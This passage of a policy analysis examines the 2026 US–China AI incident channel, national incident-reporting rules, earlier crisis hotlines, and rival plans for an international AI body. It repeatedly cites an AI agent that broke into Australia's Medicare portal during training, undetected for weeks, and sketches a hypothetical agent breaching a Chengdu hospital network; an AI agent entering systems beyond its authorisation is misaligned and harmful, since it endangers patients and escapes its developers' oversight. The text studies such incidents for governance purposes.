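In a body that includes rivals and decides by consensus, as the FSB does, a single member could keep an emergency power going indefinitely if every member had to agree to end it, or end it too soon if every member had to agree to renew it. Ending too soon seems the safer mistake, because governments could still use their national powers. A permanent international power over data centres would also give both Washington and Beijing a strong reason never to join.

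## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an *incident channel*, a dedicated line for warning each other about AI incidents. This is a much smaller commitment than a standing body, because neither country has to give an outsider power over its companies. By late November they had not said when the channel would open, what should trigger a warning or who would answer one. Neither country seems to have a national law that clearly requires AI developers to report a break-in abroad by one of their AI agents, so even with a working channel, a government might not know about an incident it should warn the other about.

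### What the two governments agreed

President Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account of the results that night, and China published a list of eight outcomes the next day. A news report, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), quotes the AI passages from both, which are nearly identical and only a few sentences long.

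| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agree on their establishment |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for SI incidents | Agreed, for AI incidents |

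President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, the two leaders agreed to use the term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The difference is probably harmless while both governments mean AI in general. But researchers usually reserve the term for systems far more capable than people, so an official who wanted to avoid sending a warning could argue that an ordinary coding agent doesn't qualify.

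The dialogue and the channel are separate commitments. The dialogue is a series of meetings, and delaying one by a month does little harm, but the channel is for live incidents and needs someone on duty at all hours.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying that the first round of a US–China dialogue on AI took place during trade talks in the United States in September. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, says that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it. American and Chinese officials had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, so this was the first dialogue only under the trade mechanism. That mechanism gives AI the attention of two senior officials who meet often. But either government could cancel a meeting about runaway agents over a tariff dispute, and neither official runs the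 agencies that would investigate such agents.

Much less is known about the channel. InfoCom notes that the White House gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not name the staff or describe what should happen after an alert. The two texts set no time for a reply and place no duty on companies. By comparison, the nuclear convention of 1986 requires a contact point available at all times, and the health regulations give a government 24 hours to answer a question.

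### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the next round of talks to cover ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in command of them. He also described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September he had mentioned agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups as other possible subjects (Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*).

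In EconoTimes' account of the speech, each government would notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. This sensibly puts the duty on the country that can read the developer's logs, but it leaves out the victim, who may notice the incident first without knowing whose model is responsible. China's public summary did not mention the work on testing or human control that Bessent described.

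Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) reports that the two leaders also agreed to write an action plan for the overall relationship. None of these accounts reports that the incident channel had opened or been given any rules.

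The summit's main result on AI was about military use. Back in the United States on 20 November, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes further than the position Presidents Biden and Xi took in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put the 2024 position in writing, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks includes the new one. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the new agreement.

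Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (24 November 2026) described the next round of the dialogue as still due that month. UDN gives the date as 27 November, but this was announced in advance and does not establish that the meeting took place. According to the public record as of 24 November, the two countries had held one round of talks and agreed to open a channel, but had not announced that the channel was working.

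### What each government needs at home

Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each country would first need its own rules obliging large AI developers to disclose serious incidents. The two governments could then settle how grave an incident must be before one warns the other. They would probably also need technical experts for this work, whether at their present AI safety institutes or at newly created regulators.

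China already has rules that require fast reporting of cyberattacks. The Cyberspace Administration, its main internet regulator, put these measures into force in November 2025. They sort incidents into four grades by criteria such as the number of people affected and the money lost, and incidents in the top three grades must be reported. American rules for AI developers allow more time for reporting but fit AI incidents better.

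| Rule | Who reports | Time allowed | First recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's cyber incident measures | Operators of critical infrastructure | 1 hour | Sector regulator and police |
| China's cyber incident measures | Most other network operators | 4 hours | Provincial internet regulator |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent danger to life | State emergency office, or an authority able to respond |
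| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | State government |

The Chinese measures mainly cover reporting by the victim of an incident. A hospital in Chengdu would have to report that its records system had failed, but it is less clear that a developer in Beijing would have to report that its agent had caused a failure in Chicago, because the measures focus on harm to China's own networks and society. Such a duty could fit into China's existing emergency system. In February 2025 the government revised its national emergency plan and listed AI safety among the risks officials must prepare for, alongside epidemics and cyberattacks.

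China's AI Safety Governance Framework partly fills the gap, but it is only guidance, so a developer that ignores it breaks no law unless a binding regulation contains the same requirement. A national standards committee wrote it in 2024 under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration and revised it in September 2025. It has since reached version 3.0. The first version listed loss of human control over AI as a risk. The 2025 version expanded on this and proposed grading risks by where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely it has spread.

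In the United States, developers' duties to report AI incidents come from state law, and a report made to California or New York does not automatically reach the federal official who would contact Beijing. A 2022 federal law provides for critical infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but that duty falls on the victims of an incident. Congress could extend it to AI developers, but that looks unlikely soon, because Trump, in recent remarks quoted by VOA, opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology.

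A contract might establish incident reporting faster than a law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing office, has had agreements with leading developers since 2024, when it had a different name. These agreements could require developers to tell the office within a day if an AI agent enters a foreign computer system, which would give Washington information to send to Beijing. The requirement would bind only the companies that signed, and they could withdraw from the agreements.

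### An agent in a hospital network

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on incidents that cause serious harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose an American developer is training an agent to do research, and the agent breaks into the network of a large hospital in Chengdu, where the admissions system stops working at 2 a.m. The channel exists, but its only rules are those published so far.

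1. Hospital staff switch to paper and find that someone has been using a stolen password from rented servers in Virginia. They cannot tell whether this is a criminal, a spy or an AI agent.
2. If the hospital counts as critical infrastructure, it must report within an hour. For a major incident, the sector regulator then has half an hour to inform the national authorities, so Beijing could know by 3.30.
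3. Officials in Beijing must decide whether this is an attack. The servers' location proves little, since anyone can rent them.
4. Beijing asks Washington through the channel whether an American company was running an agent on those servers. It is mid-afternoon in Washington, but no rule says who should receive the question or how soon to answer.
5. Washington asks the developers. If the company responsible has not noticed the breach, as OpenAI had not for up to 54 days in the Medicare case, the honest answer is that nobody knows.
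6. If the company does find the agent in its logs, it stops the run and Washington tells Beijing that the breach was an accident.

The fifth step is probably the most dangerous, because the other side can't tell an honest "we don't know" from a refusal to admit an attack, and the hospital may be turning ambulances away in the meantime. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria for sending and responding to alerts, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

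Even the sixth step may not settle the matter, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. Suppose Chinese analysts think there is a 30 per cent chance that the break-in was deliberate. They expect Washington to say "accident" after every real accident and after 80 per cent of deliberate attacks. Once they receive the message, the chance that it was an attack is:

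(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 26%

The message alone has hardly changed the analysts' minds. Washington could also send the agent's log, with the time of each command, which the hospital could check against its own records. If the analysts believe Washington would hand over such a log after only 10 per cent of deliberate attacks, the chance that this attack was deliberate falls to about 4 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why the channel would need to carry evidence the victim can check. A log can be limited to what the agent did inside the hospital, so sending it need not reveal how the model works.

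The reverse case is harder. Several leading Chinese models are free to download, so the agent in a Chicago hospital might be a Chinese model that a criminal was running in a third country. The developer would have no logs, and Beijing could truthfully say it knew nothing, but Washington might not believe it. In his interview on 20 November, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models already being used in cyberattacks (The Straits Times).

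Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. The hospital case is hard to sort this way because the victim doesn't yet know which kind of incident it is facing. A useful rule would let either side send a question as soon as it suspects a foreign agent, and would require a first reply within hours, even if only to confirm that the search has begun.

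### The record of earlier hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two countries agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. It carried typed text rather than speech, which gave each side time to translate and think.

The line proved useful during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when the two governments exchanged about 20 messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an attack. This is the best precedent for an AI warning, since one rival explained an alarming event to the other while it was still happening.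 The message was easy to believe because Soviet ships nearby could see where the aircraft went.

In 2013 the United States and Russia adapted a similar line for cyber incidents, agreeing to send warnings through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which already exchanged arms control messages around the clock. In October 2016 the Obama administration used this link to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. Russia received the message but admitted nothing, and such a line can do little about an act that the other government has chosen to commit.

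The record with China is worse. The American and Chinese presidents got a direct line in 1998, but when American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin took about a week to accept a call from President Bill Clinton. The two countries' defence ministries opened their own line in 2008. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

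These refusals were deliberate. Beijing has tended to treat talks as a favour to withhold from governments that offend it, whereas Washington treats them as a safety measure that matters most when relations are bad. Chinese officials have also worried that a reliable crisis line would make American forces bolder near China's coast. That worry applies less to AI, because neither government wants uncontrolled AI agents in its hospitals. But an AI incident could easily happen during a quarrel over Taiwan, and Beijing might then not answer the call.

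Lower-level contacts have also broken down. In August 2022 China cancelled several military meetings after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Regular contact resumed only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. Obama and Xi had agreed to a cyber hotline in 2015, but it lapsed, and the talks that supported it stopped after 2017.

The US and Chinese militaries were on better terms in late 2026. In September they promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible" (Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval officers held safety talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The Shanghai talks took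 place just after the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, which Beijing opposed. That they went ahead is mildly encouraging, though a dispute over exports is a much weaker test than the balloon was.

An AI channel would therefore be more likely to work if it did not depend on a minister agreeing to take a call. A duty officer can read a written message even while the leaders refuse to speak. Even if no one replied, the hospital could start looking for the agent.

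### What analysts expect

Most analysts who have commented on the channel favour it but expect little from it soon. Triolo told VOA that it could remain useful when tensions are high if both sides protect the sensitive information they exchange. That condition is hard to meet. Chinese rules from 2021 require technology suppliers to report newly found software flaws to the government within two days, and American officials fear that China's intelligence services exploit these flaws. A warning that identified the flaw an AI agent had used would raise the same fear, though an early warning could leave that detail out.

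Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official at the Council on Foreign Relations, is more doubtful. He thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the two countries can achieve. China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which gives each side a reason to withhold information. He still sees the dialogue as a way to build confidence and understand the risks. His objection is strong against sharing test methods, which could help a competitor improve its models, but weaker against telling a hospital that an AI agent is inside its network.

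Sisson expects no breakthrough from the next round but thinks even a modest agreement could support later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would have the two countries start by discussing how each sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington research organisation, is concerned with military AI and complains in VOA that there are too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or worsen a war. Working through such scenarios together would suit the dialogue because officials could disagree about an imaginary case without accusing anyone.

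Gilad Abiri's Caixin article proposes that the two governments next address what developers must do before they release a system. Preventing a breach is better than reporting one, but the governments would have to agree on rules for their most valuable companies, and Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Release rules also would not have covered the Medicare breach, because it happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise. An agreement to warn each other seems a more achievable next step.

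Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis*, a post for the Institute for Security and Technology, that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. The Washington–Moscow line offers an easy way to form one. Its operators have long sent each other test messages every hour, often passages from books, so that both sides know the equipment works and somebody is there. American and Chinese duty officers could do the same before their governments agree on a threshold, and a missed reply would be an early sign of trouble.

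## Competing plans for who should belong to an AI body

The incident channel links only two governments, so it would not have carried a warning about the Medicare breach to Australia. In 2026 there were several competing ideas about who should found a wider body. OpenAI wanted the United States to lead and China to join. China founded its own organisation. Finland and Norway proposed an international agency, and Chesterman and Hall wanted middle powers to begin without waiting for the United States and China.

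Only China's plan has produced an organisation, and the United States is not a member. None of the plans has yet created a desk that could receive an urgent warning.

### The American-led proposals

In May OpenAI backed a global AI body led by the United States, with China as a member. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, describes a formal organisation of leading governments. The organisation would develop safety benchmarks for advanced models, share information about risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. Of these functions, sharing information about vulnerabilities is the closest to notification, but the article mentions no deadlines or duty staff.

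OpenAI's proposal became public on 14 May, while President Trump was visiting China. He and President Xi agreed on that trip to open an AI dialogue, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. That made it a good moment to suggest Chinese membership, but American leadership was always going to be hard for Beijing to accept. China tolerates a large American vote in the IMF partly because the Fund lends money and gives China a vote. OpenAI proposed including China without saying how much influence China would have.

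In the Financial Times on 2 July, Altman made a second proposal, which he called a "simple framework". Chesterman and Hall describe it as a US-led forum of governments, independent technical experts and others. They consider it better than leaving each country to improvise, but object that Altman never mentions the UN. They don't say whether he still wanted China to be a member.

It is also unclear from these accounts whether AI developers would have seats or votes in either body. OpenAI has an interest in the answer because the body would share information about the company's failures.

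### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* reports that the signatories included ten African and twelve Asian countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. The full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* also includes Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Pakistan and South Africa. It does not include India or any G7 or EU country.

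Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam joined the earlier signatories on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By mid-August WAICO had 38 signatories.

Governments have begun to ratify the agreement they signed. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, and a foreign ministry spokesman quoted by Xinhua said China was the first country to do so. Russia's government has also accepted it. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian business news site Klerk.ru, says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, although this may be the date of Russia's own decree.

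WAICO is formally open to any state, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an account by a European standards office in China. A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also admit observers and set up working groups. SESEC does not explain how the Council votes, which a rival state would want to know first. China hosts the headquarters in Shanghai and holds the treaty documents, which gives it considerable influence whatever the voting rule is.

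WAICO has no evident role in emergencies, and the warning system Xi announced at its launch is for weather. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a summary by a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. Kazakhstan's summary of the agreement limits the organisation to civilian purposes, so it would probably stay out of military incidents.

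CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, says little is known about how WAICO will work or who will pay for it. It thinks WAICO mostly brings together AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, especially poorer ones. That seems fair so far, although WAICO is only a few months old. Xi has promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and many members may value these more than a crisis alert system they hope never to use.

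The Council could later use a working group to set up an incident desk. The desk might receive reports of failures in Chinese models, but it would have no direct contact with the American developers behind the 2026 breaches. If an OpenAI agent broke into a hospital in Jakarta, Indonesia's membership would not improve its access to OpenAI's logs.

### Finland and Norway's proposal

Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries want an international agency to oversee frontier AI. A former OECD chief of staff writes in IPS Journal that the proposal includes common safety protocols, mandatory risk assessments before a model's release and independent evaluations. The agency would set standards and coordinate a collective response when AI systems cross dangerous capability thresholds.

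This is the only one of the new plans with an explicit response role, but the agency would respond when a model crosses a capability threshold rather than when an incident occurs. A model could cross a threshold without ever leaving the laboratory, for example if its developer finds in testing that it can help design a dangerous virus. The Medicare agent got into a government portal without any sign that it had crossed one, so an agency that waited for a new capability could miss a breach by an ordinary agent.

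The IPS Journal article argues that the proposal should go further and include mandatory risk registries and an emergency mechanism like the one the United States and China are working on. It also raises a practical problem for all these plans. Banking committees work well because each country sends officials with similar responsibilities, but only a few countries have an AI ministry, and none of those ministries can investigate or punish companies. An AI agency might therefore bring together a telecoms minister, an intelligence chief and a trade official with very different powers at home.

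The IPS Journal account doesn't cover admission, leadership or whether companies would have a seat. The compulsory assessments would fall mainly on American and Chinese developers, since neither Finland nor Norway has a frontier developer. The agency would need cooperation from Washington and Beijing to enforce the assessments where the models are developed.

### A coalition of middle powers

Chesterman and Hall propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that a coalition of willing states could start. They name Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states as having the interest and ability to build support for it. Scientific institutions, civil society groups and "responsible companies" would take part from the beginning, but companies would not control the discussions.

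The body would need the United States and China in the long run, but neither could delay its start. Chesterman and Hall argue that the main divide is between governments and private companies, because every state must deal with technology it did not build and barely oversees. The Medicare breach, which became public eleven weeks after their article, fits this argument well.

The agency would support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments strengthen their regulators, and host a trusted forum for information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. It could draw on the existing network of national AI institutes, which already share methods for evaluating models. This work could improve the content of a warning, but the article doesn't specify who would receive one or how quickly they would have to pass it on.

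Chesterman and Hall praise the UN because every country has a seat there, and they criticise Altman's framework as selective, but their own agency would also begin with a selected group. They argue that waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis and that the coalition would gain legitimacy as it grew. This is reasonable if the admission terms are public from the start, but they don't set out any terms.

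### The United Nations

The UN considered an emergency role before any of these plans appeared. In December 2023 its AI Advisory Body listed monitoring risks, reporting incidents and coordinating emergency response among the functions that AI governance would need. It allowed 36 months for the emergency response function, a period that would have ended in December 2026 if work had begun at once. Chesterman and Hall were both involved in the body's work.

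The Advisory Body's final report, in September 2024, made seven recommendations, none of which would have created an emergency service. It suggested that states might need a stronger institution later if the risks became more serious. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up two of the recommended bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Both are useful for slower work, but neither is designed to respond to emergencies.

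The Security Council can meet at short notice, and it took up AI on 23 September 2026, when Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei briefed it. According to IPS Journal, the scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, was the only speaker from neither the industry nor a member government. Many members said the Council should not intrude on the work of other UN agencies. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that governments cannot govern a technology they do not understand. A year earlier he had told the Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

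The UN Security Council has a poor record on fast emergencies. It can issue binding orders, but any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto them. It did not adopt its first resolution on COVID-19 until 1 July 2020, more than three months after the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, largely because the United States and China disagreed over whether the text should mention the WHO. However, permanent members cannot veto a decision to hold a meeting, so the Council could at least hear about an AI emergency that began in the United States or China.

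One way to make UN rules acceptable to rivals is to have only a few. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) proposes binding rules only for extreme dangers, such as loss of control over a frontier system. The rules would apply to models that are far more capable than earlier ones and took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Since the rules would depend on what a model can do, they would treat American and Chinese models alike. In return, poorer countries would get help adapting open models and sharing computing facilities.

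Equal rules for equal capabilities are easier to defend to a rival than rules written for one country's companies. But Stauffacher leaves common formats for reporting incidents to voluntary cooperation. A crisis body would need something closer to a firm duty to warn, with more freedom over everything else. A size threshold could also miss a smaller model that causes a serious breach.

### The plans compared

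In the table, "open" means that the published accounts of a plan leave the point unsettled.

| Plan | Founders | Who may join | Leader | Place of companies | Real-time role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Leading governments | China included; other terms open | United States | Open | None described, only information sharing |
| Altman, July 2026 | Open | Governments, experts and others; terms open | United States | Open | None described, only a forum |
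| WAICO | China and 28 other states | Any state | Council of members, with China as host | No seat described | None so far |
| Finland, Norway and others | More than 20 states | Open | Open | Open, but developers must assess models before release | Coordinated response to dangerous capabilities |
| Chesterman and Hall | Willing states, scientists, civil society and companies | A coalition first, with wider membership later | An independent agency | They take part without control | None described, only a forum and reporting standards |
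| UN AI Advisory Body, 2023–24 | UN members | All UN members | Open | Open | Considered in 2023, not recommended in 2024 |
| UN Security Council | Already exists | Five permanent members and ten elected ones | Presidency rotates monthly | They may brief it when invited | Can meet quickly, but five states hold vetoes |

### Starting with both rivals

A body that included the United States and China from the start would cover most frontier developers and the governments best able to stop those developers' models. Smaller countries would benefit greatly even if they had little say.

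The two governments can still agree on a common text in a larger group. *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article, notes that G20 innovation ministers, including China's, agreed on a statement about new technologies on 2 September. But the statement covered easy subjects, such as workforce training and policies that favour innovation, and did not require anyone to admit that a company had lost control of an agent.

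The main difficulty is that either rival could stall the project before it began, and neither is likely to accept the other as leader. Early membership also does not guarantee lasting support. The United States and China both backed the OECD's 2021 agreement on a 15 per cent minimum corporate tax, but Trump withdrew American support as soon as he returned to office.

A voting rule could limit the damage a reluctant member does after joining. Under the OECD's anti-bribery convention, members approve reports on each country by "consensus minus one", so a country cannot block the report on itself. An AI body could use the same rule for alerts, so that the United States could not suppress a warning about an American model. But the rule would not stop a country's close ally from objecting on its behalf. A duty to pass on warnings without a vote would be safer.

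### Starting with allies and admitting rivals later

Allies can begin quickly because they already trust one another. This approach has worked well for the International Energy Agency, which Western governments and Japan founded in November 1974, about a year after the Arab oil embargo began. Most members must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, and members have released stocks together in several crises, including after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

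Past international bodies give less reason to expect that rivals can be admitted later. Full members of the International Energy Agency must belong to the OECD, so China, the world's largest oil importer, could join only as an associate, in 2015. The Financial Stability Board widened from the G7 to the G20, but only after ten years and a financial crisis. The G7 also admitted Russia in the late 1990s and excluded it in 2014 after it annexed Crimea.

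China also has less reason to wait for an invitation now that it has founded WAICO. An allied body would already have written its threshold, reporting form and voting rules by the time it approached Beijing. Chinese officials could reasonably ask why they should adopt rules that American allies designed partly with Chinese models in mind.

The IAEA's early history suggests that allies could write a first draft of an AI warning agreement on their own, provided they invited China to join the talks before they finished it. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953, and the United States and seven friendly governments began drafting its statute without the Soviet Union. In 1956 the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined the talks while the text could still change. The agency opened in 1957 with both rivals as members.

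### Starting with middle powers

Middle powers can begin without settling whether Washington or Beijing leads. They also have some leverage over developers, because frontier companies want to sell to Europe, India and Japan. A group of these governments could require companies to report break-ins as a condition of selling in their markets. This is plausible because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already accepted reporting deadlines by signing the EU's code of practice. Australia would have benefited from such a rule in the Medicare case even if the US government had taken no part.

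A body without the great powers would be weaker because it would exclude the states with the most information. Middle powers have built successful agreements without the great powers before. Canada led the campaign for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which has more than 150 parties although the United States, China and Russia never joined. But a country can destroy its own mines whatever the others do, whereas members of an AI body could not warn anyone about a breach known only to a laboratory in California or Beijing.

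Some middle powers also depend on American permission to use the most capable models. According to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*, the US government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 12 June. If Washington disliked a new agency, it could limit what American companies shared with the agency's members.

The group that Chesterman and Hall suggest would not look neutral to China either. They name eight countries individually, and at least five of these belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips, minerals and AI infrastructure. None of the eight was a founding member of WAICO. Adding Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, which were founding members, would give the coalition a better claim to neutrality between the two rivals. It would also make the coalition harder to organise, because those three countries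 want access to AI at least as much as they want rules for it.

For an AI warning system, I expect the middle-power route to be the easiest to start and the allied route to give the best information early on.

### Two groups in parallel

Separate American and Chinese groups are already forming. The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reports that the American group, Pax Silica, had grown from seven founders in December 2025 to 25 signatories by August, when the Chinese group, WAICO, had 38. The two groups have different purposes, and neither handles emergencies.

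Countries can belong to both groups, but Washington may try to stop this. The State Department drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed its AI Opportunity Statement in June, warning them against "duplicative initiatives". The draft did not name China or WAICO, but The Next Web has little doubt that it was aimed at them. The letter was still unsent in mid-August. If Washington sent it and its partners complied, fewer countries would be able to pass a warning from one group to the other.

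WAICO's relationship with the UN is also ambiguous. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing Caixin, describes WAICO as an attempt to shape technology governance outside the UN system. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. China says it supports the UN as the main channel for governing AI.

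The two groups could exchange warnings without merging. WAICO's Council may grant observer status to intergovernmental organisations as well as to states, so an agency founded by allies or middle powers could request it and offer WAICO the same in return. Each secretariat would need a phone number for the other's duty officer, and the two would need to agree on a format for alerts. A hospital in Jakarta could learn of a breach that a laboratory in California had reported to the other group, without American and Chinese officials having to accept each other's leadership.

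## Whether the precedents carry over to AI

The main argument for a shared AI crisis body is that China, Russia and the United States already belong to the same financial institutions, so they could also belong to the same AI body. This assumes that AI emergencies resemble financial crises in the ways that made sharing possible. The assumption holds fairly well for sharing a short warning, but poorly for sharing the details of how a model failed.

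### The argument from finance

People who make the comparison rarely spell it out. A reasonable reconstruction has five premises.

1. Harm that starts in one country spreads to others.
2. Every member gains from hearing about it early.
3. Public authorities hold the facts, so governments have something to share.
4. Sharing those facts costs a government little.
5. Membership brings benefits that a government would not want to lose.

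If all five conditions hold, a government has good reason to join, report and stay, even if an enemy is also a member. Finance meets the conditions reasonably well, but AI meets only some of them.

### Shared harm and early warning

In finance, a country that damages its rival often damages itself. Henry Paulson, the US Treasury secretary in 2008, wrote in his memoir that Russian officials had urged China to join them in selling the bonds of two large American mortgage companies, a sale that would have deepened the crisis. Russia denied this. By Paulson's account, China refused. It had an obvious reason to, since it owned hundreds of billions of dollars of similar bonds.

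AI incidents also cross borders, but they may not harm the country where they start. No American service stopped working when OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal. The comparison with finance is weak for a break-in at a single foreign server. The closest match to a financial panic is a danger that can spread back to the country where it started, such as a stolen model that anyone can run or a disease designed with a model's help.

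China has become more interested in early warning. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees American proposals for limits as a trap. Since the Geneva meeting, China's top authorities have called for preparing for AI emergencies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Mythos also alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026.

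Warnings also require much less of Beijing than limits do, because a government gives up nothing by reading a warning. Both rivals probably gain from receiving warnings, but they have less reason to send them.

### Companies hold the facts

A bank supervisor who hears of trouble at a bank can usually inspect its books. In AI, Wilkinson and colleagues point out, private companies control most of the relevant data on what models can do and how they fail, so a government that is willing to share information may have none to send.

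*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It relied on public information available up to the end of August, so it could have missed confidential arrangements between companies and security agencies.

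Developers may also be losing track of their own systems because they increasingly use AI to oversee AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that human operators may struggle to verify the results of this oversight. A company's honest report could then rest on the judgement of a monitoring model that nobody has checked.

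An industry centre could collect some of the missing facts. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the AI security field, ranks sharing information about incidents second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Its options include an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which companies in the same industry warn one another of attacks. American financial firms have had one since 1999. Gomez and colleagues suggest anonymising any data that developers pool. Anonymised data can still reveal patterns, but during a live incident it would not help a hospital that needs to know whose agent is in its network.

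Companies would also need a reason to report incidents. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for frontier models, recommends protecting developers from liability when they disclose an incident. This could encourage prompt reporting, but it would be unfair if victims lost their right to compensation. A narrower protection could bar the report itself as evidence in court but leave the company liable for the break-in.
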